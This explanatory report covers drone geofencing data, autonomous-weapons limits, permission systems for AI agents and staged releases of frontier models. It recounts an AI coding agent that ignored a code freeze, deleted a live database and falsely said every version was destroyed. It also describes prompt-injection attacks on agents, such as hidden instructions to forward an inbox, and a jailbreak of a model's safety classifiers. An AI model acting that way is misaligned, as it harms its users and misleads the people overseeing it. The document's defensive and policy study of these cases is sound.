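Brendan Schulman, DJI's former policy head, objected that automatic geofencing had helped aviation safety, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. ASSURE's researchers predicted more incursions around airports, prisons and other protected places, but they had finished collecting data before the change and so could not test the prediction.

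The change looks like a natural experiment, because a widely used limit disappeared on a known date. The FAA publishes quarterly counts of reported drone sightings near airports. Reports rise in warm weather, so it makes sense to compare the same months in different years. The figures for the first quarters of 2024 and 2025 come from Drone Industry Review (2025), a trade site, and the rest come from *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026).

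| Months | With lockouts | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 327 (2024) | 411 (2025), 320 (2026) |
| April to June | | 617 (2025), 601 (2026) |
| October to December | 382 (2019) | 304 (2025) |

The first quarter of 2025, nearly all of which came after DJI removed the lockouts, had 26% more drone sightings than the same months of 2024. A year later, with the lockouts still gone, the count was slightly lower than in 2024. The figures show no sign of a large, lasting increase.

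They can't rule out a smaller effect, or even show which direction it went. The FAA counts reports from pilots, police and the public, and some are probably mistaken. In June 2026 the crew of a United Airlines flight reported a possible drone near Newark, and the FAA found no evidence of an unauthorized drone. Three days later a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet, but an inspection found no damage to the plane.

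The number of reports also depends on how many people are looking. Weeks of news about mysterious drones over New Jersey in late 2024 may have made people more likely to report what they saw early the next year. NASA ASRS, a voluntary reporting program for aviation, similarly warns that the several thousand reports it might receive in a year could represent more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. The FAA's totals also don't separate DJI's drones from other makes or adjust for the number of flights. And pilots had to accept an update to get the new zones, so the lockouts didn't all disappear on the same day.

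The wildfire figures are even harder to interpret. Avitt reports 218 drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025, compared with a seven-year national total of 125. But 184 of the 2025 sightings came from two Los Angeles fires that started the week before DJI's change. A drone hit a firefighting plane there on January 9, four days before the change, and left a hole in its wing. The total also depends heavily on the source, as the Interior Department recorded only 53 incursions during wildfires in 2025.

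Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether the lockouts prevented many incursions. For better evidence, researchers could use Remote ID receivers to count DJI flights inside the old no-fly zones before and after January 2025, and compare them with flights just outside. ASSURE already has data from before that date at several airports and has planned a follow-up study.

### Limits on autonomous weapons

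The pilots in these examples decide where their drones go. An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For instance, an armed drone might circle over an area and dive at anything its sensors identify as a tank. The person who launches it doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when or where.

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. For the rest, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical area and scale of use. It also wanted governments to use them only where civilians aren't present, and to make sure that a person can supervise them and switch them off.

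The limits on time, area and scale are meant to keep human judgement connected to what the weapon does. Before an attack, a commander must judge whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. With an autonomous weapon, she might make that judgement only once, at launch, and it must stay correct until the weapon stops operating.

Suppose an operator launches an armed drone at noon over a valley that was empty of civilians at 11:30. If the drone can operate for 20 minutes, her information will probably still be accurate when it stops. If it can operate for six hours, families fleeing the next town may be on the road by then. Limiting the area also reduces how much she has to know. A circle with a radius of one kilometer covers about three square kilometers, while one with a radius of five kilometers covers about 79.

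A limit on scale restricts how many strikes can follow from one decision. Destroying one truck near a village may be lawful, but destroying ten could cut off the village's water and block the road to its hospital. The commander can't weigh that harm properly if she doesn't know how many strikes there will be.

The ICRC didn't propose a maximum number of minutes or kilometers. This is reasonable, because an hour over open sea may be safer than five minutes over a city. But armed forces must then choose the numbers themselves, much as Waymo has to decide what "widespread" snow means, and outsiders are far less likely to see the limits that armed forces choose.

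Governments disagree more about whether to make these limits binding than about the limits themselves. In May 2023, a group of government experts meeting under a UN weapons convention agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. The group, which includes the United States and Russia, works by consensus. Russia has argued that existing law is enough, while the United States has preferred voluntary commitments. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution to continue work on the subject, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

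The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had called for a binding treaty by 2026. The expert group had a more modest mandate to draft elements of an instrument for the convention's review conference in November 2026, without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be legally binding. Because the group needs consensus, a single government can block a binding text.

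## How can an AI agent's permissions be limited to a task and a period?

A commander can limit an armed drone to a radius and a number of minutes, but a radius would be meaningless for an AI agent, which may run on a server in one country and spend money in another. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes such agents as language models that are given tools, credentials and an objective, and then choose their own actions. An agent's "place" is the set of websites, files, accounts and tools it can reach. An agent with the password to a mailbox can act in that mailbox wherever its server is.

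Under the principle of least privilege, an old rule in security engineering, a program gets only the access its job requires. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, observes that companies often instead give an agent every permission an employee in its role might ever need, and leave those permissions in place whether or not the current task uses them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*, and better permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance.

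### One booking, check by check

Suppose Dana asks an AI travel agent to book her a flight on Corvid Air. At 10:00 her bank issues the agent a permission token, a digital credential that states what its holder may do, on which resources and until when. This one allows payments to Corvid Air, up to $500 in total, until 10:30. The bank signs the token, so the agent can't change the limits without the bank noticing.

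The bank also runs the gate. For every payment, the gate checks the signature, the time, the merchant and the running total.

| Time | Request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:08 | $430 fare, Corvid Air | Allow | Total is $430 |
| 10:10 | $45 seat, Corvid Air | Allow | Total is $475 |
| 10:11 | $60 bag, Corvid Air | Refuse | Total would be $535 |
| 10:14 | $20 airport shuttle, another company | Refuse | Wrong merchant |
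| 10:31 | $15 meal, Corvid Air | Refuse | Token has expired |

The bag costs far less than $500, so a gate that checked each payment separately would allow the purchase. Like Larkspur's limit of ten robots, a spending limit works only if the gate keeps a running total.

The agent can now ask for another $35. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when needed. Only Dana can approve the request, and if she does, the bank issues a new token. Corvid's website might display a message that her budget is now $900, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that information an agent finds while working can influence its decisions without giving it any authority.

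Dana should also have to approve a swap. If the agent offers to exchange its token for one worth $200 at a rival airline, the new token is for a smaller sum but permits payments that the old one didn't.

Expiry is harder to handle because a payment can start before the deadline and finish after it. Say Corvid's website is slow, so the agent submits the $430 payment at 10:29 and the airline tries to collect at 10:31. If the gate checks only on submission, the payment goes through after the deadline, but checking on collection may leave Dana with a reservation and no ticket. The bank could avoid both problems by setting the money aside at 10:29 and honoring that one payment when the airline collects.

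If the connection drops instead, it may be unclear whether the payment went through. Zhou and Zhang warn that retrying an operation whose outcome is unknown can carry it out twice, so an agent with a fresh token might buy Dana a second ticket. The agent needs to check her bookings first, so it would be sensible to let it keep reading them for a while after its permission to pay has ended.

A token can also last too long. If the agent finishes at 10:12, it can still spend $25 over the next 18 minutes. Dana no longer needs that permission, but a thief might use it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorizing each action correctly and keeping privileges minimal over their whole life. Dana's token achieves only the first. The bank should cancel the token when the task is done and keep the 10:30 expiry as a fallback.

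### Handing work to a second agent

If the travel agent passes the choice of seat to a second agent, that agent needs only some of the permissions in the original token. It could have its own token that covers only seats on Corvid flights, up to $45, for five minutes.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) treat this kind of delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware", and require the scope of the permissions to narrow each time one agent delegates to another. They argue that OAuth, the standard that lets an app use someone's account without learning the password, is poorly suited to this. The contents of an OAuth token can't change after the service issues it, and a chain of agents would need several nested tokens.

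Cryptography can ensure that a helper agent never gets more access than its parent agent had, but it can't determine how much the helper should get. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system in which the parent agent proposes the helper's permissions, within a ceiling set for the whole task before the parent has read any outside text. A careless parent could still give the helper every permission under that ceiling.

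Narrowing each token doesn't limit the total either. If the travel agent keeps its $500 and gives three helpers $100 each, every helper has less than its parent, but together the four can spend $800. They need to count their spending against one shared total. If Dana cancels the trip, the cancellation has to reach all the helpers, because a delegated agent can keep working after its parent changes its plan.

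### Instructions and gates

Dana could have told the agent to spend no more than $500 at Corvid Air instead of using a token. A good model would probably obey almost every time. But the model would then have to enforce the limit on itself, and a prompt injection attack could lead it to break that limit. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that an agent will follow them. An external gate applies the same rule whatever the model has read.

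An agent can break an instruction even when no attacker is involved. In July 2025 SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code for its customers. SaaStr had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and says it gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code, then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

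The agent also told SaaStr that it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and SaaStr got its data back. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

The freeze was a time limit that existed only as text. SaaStr said enforcing it was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". There was also no limit on place, because Replit used one database for both testing and live customer data. Giving the agent a database login that couldn't delete anything would have been a sufficient gate, with no need to detect a freeze.

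Replit's chief executive responded within days (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). According to SaaStr, Replit began to separate the two databases automatically and to keep the agent out of the live one by default. It also planned a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. SaaStr thought the separation would have prevented the deletion, but doubted that the new mode would enforce a freeze. Replit had fixed the limit on where the agent could act, but customers were still largely responsible for limiting when it could act.

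*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough for the task. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

Developers can also install a gate that checks too little. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three popular toolkits for building agents. By default, all three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but they don't check each use of a tool against the agent's permissions. In Dana's case, such a gate would control whether the agent could make payments at all, but it wouldn't check the merchant or the amount. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limits at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs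 the tool, the details of the action, how much data comes back, and what a helper receives.

### Working out what a task needs

Dana named an airline and a budget, so her bank knew what to put in the token. Most requests are vaguer. If she asks an agent to sort out her expenses, a person or a program has to work out which accounts the agent needs.

Fixing permissions by role is the simplest approach. Noyan compared it with predicting permissions from the task description, using 600 invented tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task's label listed which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading the database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks, tested it on the other 100, and gave riskier permissions more weight in the results.

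Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total of all 15 permissions. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%, but 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed and would fail or have to go back to a person. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold needed permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks while keeping its precision at 0.90 or above, and no version met both conditions.

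The 84.4% figure also makes strict systems look better than they are. It counts every permission removed, including necessary ones, so a gate that granted no permissions would score 100%.

Making the model more lenient helps only partly. At its most lenient setting, it still denied 16% of tasks at least one permission they needed, while granting more permissions they didn't need. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models made the same two errors, omitting permissions that a task required and granting sensitive ones that it didn't.

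All of Noyan's task descriptions were honest. An attacker who could tamper with a description might get the model to grant almost any permission within the role's limits.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system designed to keep attackers from influencing which permissions an agent gets. When a request arrives, a language model writes a policy, and ordinary software then checks every action against it. The model writes one policy per request, not one per action as Noyan describes. It receives only trusted information, such as the request itself and the user's list of email addresses, and never the contents of the emails.

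For a request to answer urgent work emails, Conseca's policy let the agent send messages only from the user's account, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The agent could not delete anything. The drawback of isolating the policy model is that it can't determine what to permit when the user asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email says, because it can't read the email.

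Tsai and Bagdasarian tested an agent on 20 computer tasks, five times each. On average, it completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. To test security, they planted one email telling the agent to forward messages about security flaws. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This is promising, but one email is far too small a test to estimate how often attacks would succeed.

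### Permissions that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the permission policy change as the agent learns more. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the policy has to expand. But one of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. This instruction also calls for more permissions and, like Alice's list, arrives as text in an email.

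In the Progent system, a language model proposes a new permissions policy, and a logic program checks whether it would allow anything the old one didn't. The change takes effect at once unless it would, in which case it needs approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of changes needed approval, few enough for a person to consider each one properly.

Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many useful tasks as before.

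In those tests the approver accepted every expansion, which Shi and colleagues meant to represent a careless user. This makes the results more impressive in one way, but it also means that the low figures depended on the policy-writing model resisting the attacks, since nobody would have stopped it from adding a harmful permission. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's output could lead Progent to relax its own restrictions. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded.

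The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Better models leave Progent fewer attacks to stop, but it still stopped most of those that remained. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of permissions that services such as Gmail and Slack have already defined. The agent submits a plan, and its software calculates the smallest set of groups that would cover the plan. The user then approves any group she hasn't granted before. On synthetic requests for ten real apps, the software added at most 7% to the running time. Proprietary language models given the job of finding the smallest set scored 70 to 83% for optimality, and open-source models scored 20 to 34%.

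The smallest set of permissions for a task isn't always unique. An agent might be able to find a free afternoon by reading either Dana's calendar or her email, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that MiniScope breaks such ties with a cost model, without discussing whether there is a single best answer. MiniScope also can't stop misuse within a group of permissions, so an agent allowed to send email can still send the wrong email.

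| System | How it chooses permissions | Test | Successful attacks | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan's classifier | Once, from the task description, within a role's limits | 100 invented office tasks | No attacks in the test | 23% of tasks lost a needed permission |
| Conseca | Once per request, from trusted information | 20 computer tasks | One planted email, blocked unless the request covered it | 12.0 tasks completed, against 14.0 with no policy |
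| Progent | Revised after each step | AgentDojo and ASB | 39.9% to 1.0%, and 70.3% to 3.9% | Little change |
| MiniScope | From the agent's plan, with the user's approval | Synthetic requests for ten apps | Not measured | Not measured |

The four systems can't be ranked from these results because each faced a different test. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the field has no agreed evaluation criteria, and argues that researchers should report wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

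### Rules that users write themselves

Users could also set the rules before the agent starts. They know what they want, and nothing the agent reads later can change those rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea in August 2026 on 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry.

Each participant supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The participants used one of three designs:

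- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had a model that let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten to them, including all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% for those who judged every action and 54% for those with the model's help. After adjustment, the gap between writing rules and judging every action was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between writing rules and having the model's help was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

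Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", so the rules rarely decided whether an action was allowed. When the assistant asked, the rule-writers approved 67% of the overreach, while participants who judged every action approved 40%. Selection could explain part of this difference, since anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no requests in it, but it can't explain all of it. The assistant asked 31 of the 35 rule-writers about the lounge pass, and 19 approved it. Even if the other four are counted as refusals, the approval rate is 54%, compared with 32% in the group that judged every action.

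The study can't show why people approved more once they had set some rules, though perhaps they relaxed. It also involved no real money, and most participants finished in about 11 minutes. Yan added some people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the gap is similar among the randomized participants alone.

The result is evidence against broad rules more than against rules in general. A rule like "Ask me before spending money" leaves every purchase to be decided when it comes up. Dana's token specifies a merchant, an amount and a deadline, so most purchases are decided in advance.

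Systems that fall back on asking the user also call for caution. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Anthropic found that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, and then built a mode for its coding agent in which models make many of these decisions. Someone who has approved many requests in a row is probably not reading the next one very carefully, though the high acceptance rate may just mean that most requests were reasonable.

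### Permission that lapses with its evidence

Dana's token expires at 10:30 whatever happens, but the reasons for trusting an agent can disappear before then. *Trust Is Not a Score* points out that a gate may permit an action after the evidence supporting it has gone stale. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposed making an agent's authority depend directly on that evidence.

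Under this proposal, evidence counts only while it is valid and applies to present conditions. Evidence can be valid but not applicable, as with Waymo's safety comparison, which may have been valid for surface streets without applying to freeways.

Shajari's main example is a trading agent that has passed its tests in calm markets. If the market becomes turbulent, the agent's software and credentials stay the same, but the test results no longer apply to the conditions it is working in. The system might then reduce the size of the agent's trades, require a person to approve them or restrict the agent to making recommendations. If the test results become applicable again, the agent can regain its authority, up to a limit set by its owner.

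An agent's limit can shrink after an order is approved but before it is executed, for example if the market turns while the order waits in a queue. Shajari gives each state of the agent's authority a version number. If the order was approved under version 41 but the current version is 42 when it reaches the front of the queue, the gate rejects it, and the agent has to apply again under the new limit. This works only if the gate checks the order at the last point before the trade takes effect.

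Shajari has built the system and tested it with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software follows its own rules in one kind of work, but not that it would prevent losses in a real market. Nobody has tested it in any other kind of work. Someone has to record in advance which evidence depends on which assumptions, and decide how much turmoil is too much. If that person forgets an assumption, the agent may keep its authority after the assumption fails.

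### Harmful sequences of permitted steps

A system that checks each of an agent's actions separately can approve every step of a theft. Suppose an agent may read a company's customer database and send requests to websites. Both permissions are useful, but together they let the agent copy the customer list to an attacker's site. Splitting the permissions between two agents doesn't necessarily help, because the first can pass the list to the second. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analyzing how permissions combine across a company's agents before anyone switches the agents on.

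Rules can forbid dangerous combinations of permissions. Noyan wrote three such rules. One barred any agent that could read the database from making web requests, except in the department whose work required both. The rules changed nothing when the task classifier was working, because the classifier never granted a forbidden combination.

Noyan then removed the classifier, leaving each agent with its department's full set of permissions. The rules now reduced the weighted total in three departments by 11.5 to 13.6%, and blocked 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The data and analytics department lost 28 of its 90 tasks. All 28 needed web requests and none needed to read an uploaded file, but the rules blocked the web requests because the agents had permission to do both.

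Of the 57 tasks blocked across the three departments, 56 would not have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan therefore suggests leaving both permissions in place and blocking the second only after the agent has used the first. This would allow nearly all of those tasks, but Noyan has not yet tested it on a working agent. Such a gate would need a record of what each agent and its helpers had done. It would still stop an analyst's agent that read last month's sales and then looked up an exchange rate, unless someone had made an exception.

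## What happens when a new AI model is released to a few users first?

Dana could use an AI travel agent only because a company had already decided to let people like her use the model behind it. Companies now often make that decision through a staged rollout, in which they release a model to a small group first and then widen access, ideally when the model passes tests they announced beforehand.

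A full staged release has four steps. The company's own staff use the model first, then partners it has picked. Professionals can then apply for access by proving who they are and what they do. The public gets access last, often to a version with some functions held back. Companies don't always follow this order, and they sometimes have to return to an earlier step.

OpenAI popularized the approach in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-writing model that it feared people would use for spam and fake news. It published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI couldn't withdraw one after releasing it, whereas a company that keeps a model on its own servers can.

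### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had proved exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it.

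Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Under the arrangement, called Project Glasswing, they would use the model only for defense, such as scanning code for flaws or trying to break into their own systems to test them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

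Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would be less careful with them. If Microsoft finds and fixes a Windows flaw in April, a criminal who gets a comparable model in July can't use that flaw against computers with the fix installed. Computers without the fix may be in more danger, because the fix can reveal the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit, or working attack, for a Windows flaw that was already public.

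On June 26, less than three months after the announcement, OpenAI introduced a model that roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. Someone still has to fix each flaw and get the fix onto everyone's computers, and a few months is a short time to do that for so many flaws.

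### The executive order and the launch

On June 2 Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations. The same day, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and officials would help them choose partners for early access. An earlier version of the order had proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

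Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", so officials would see it before even a Glasswing member did. News reports usually described the 30 days as coming before public release instead. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. But it did not change the government's other legal powers, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

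The scheme was still being planned on June 9, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

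Making a function available only to some users, as Anthropic did here, is called capability gating. It let Anthropic release most of the model's functions without waiting for the hacking ones to be safe to release. Anthropic planned a similar split for biologists, who would get the biology functions but not the hacking ones.

The split works only if the classifiers work. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. They didn't find one, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic said it probably couldn't rule out universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them in time. To help catch them, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days.

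### The directive of June 12

On June 12, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model. The directive applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026) described it as the first export control on specific AI models.

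As written, the directive was a scoped restriction that limited only who could use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Asking users for their passports would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that many companies build a model into their own tools and send it requests automatically. If a firm in Ohio had put Fable into its sales software, Anthropic might see only the firm's account and not the employee typing the question. A later section discusses limits that nobody can check.

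### Was the directive justified?

By Anthropic's account, the letter didn't describe the security concern in any detail, so outsiders have to piece together the government's case. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that someone had also posted a jailbreak on X on June 10.

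Anthropic had itself given the government reason to worry by warning that Fable's hacking skills could do serious damage without safeguards. If users could easily get past the classifiers, the general public would in effect have Mythos. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press).

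Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit.

Anthropic therefore objected to recalling a product from hundreds of millions of people over such a finding. It argued that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic called the directive disproportionate, which is a fair summary of the argument, though Anthropic's June 12 statement doesn't use the word. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law.

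Anthropic had an interest in finding the bypass harmless. But Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, read an analysis of Amazon's research and reached the same conclusion, finding no risks beyond those other public models pose.

The directive was a poor answer to the problem, unless the government had stronger, undisclosed evidence. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The directive also covered Mythos 5, whose users didn't need to bypass the cybersecurity safeguards because Anthropic had already lifted them.

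### The terms of return

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first. On June 26 the government approved its return for a set of US organizations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". This order makes sense because officials can check every organization on a short list but can't check every member of the public. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

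Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. In its June 30 post, Anthropic described one change to Fable and four commitments:

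- Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic said, agreed that they were extremely strong.
- When a new model advances abilities that matter for national security, Anthropic will let government partners test the model and its safeguards before broad release.
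- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power.
- It will work with the government and other companies toward a voluntary security standard.

The government had barred foreigners, but it restored their access once Anthropic had a better classifier and had promised more testing. Neither of those changes has anything to do with nationality, so perhaps export control was just the fastest legal tool available.

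The new classifier made Fable less useful. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. It said Amazon's technique had reached only this safety margin. The new classifier blocked the technique, but it also blocked more requests for routine coding and debugging. Within days of Fable's return, users complained about restricted coding and censored answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

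Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability, since weaker models could do the same things. It might score high on how easily someone can turn it into an attack, because the request was so simple. The June proposal didn't include a method for combining the scores or a total that would justify taking a model away from the public.

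### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI avoided a recall by restricting its next model before release. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the government had asked for the limited release. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. O'Brien reported that the administration had approved the customers, who numbered about 20, which implies that it could also have refused them.

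OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not put together a complete working attack by itself, so it fell short of the "Critical" threshold for cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. It also wanted to learn whether the safeguards would interfere with legitimate work, although twenty hand-picked customers can give only a rough idea of that, as a later section explains.

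On July 9, 13 days after the preview began, OpenAI started offering Sol to the general public. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration had approved a broad release and that federal agencies had been evaluating the model in the meantime. OpenAI's June announcement hadn't specified what result would end the preview, so the wider release depended on officials' approval rather than on passing a test announced in advance.

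OpenAI complied but argued that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the public, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. One 13-day delay probably did little harm, but the objection is stronger against a permanent system that lets officials extend delays indefinitely. The executive order capped its voluntary reviews at 30 days, but OpenAI's preview had no fixed end.

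Still, the restriction on Sol was much less disruptive than the one on Fable, because nobody outside the preview had built anything on Sol, while Fable's customers lost a model they were already using. This fits the argument in *Deployment corrections* that limits get harder to impose once people depend on a model, although Fable's customers had only three days to become dependent.

### Who gets picked

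Choosing who gets early access to a model also means choosing who gets an advantage. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model", without any law, process or oversight. *Fable's Return and Fallout* raised the related worry of regulatory capture, in which a few companies learn to use the review process to their advantage and only their models get through.

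Anthropic's choices in April are open to a similar complaint. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their smaller competitors did not have access to Mythos. The best defense of these choices is that software from companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Google runs on most of the world's computers, so helping them first protects the most people. A small group is also easier to monitor for misuse. These are good reasons, and the public could judge them because Anthropic named its launch partners. OpenAI did not name its 20 or so customers when the preview began, so outsiders could not judge whether it had similar reasons for choosing them.

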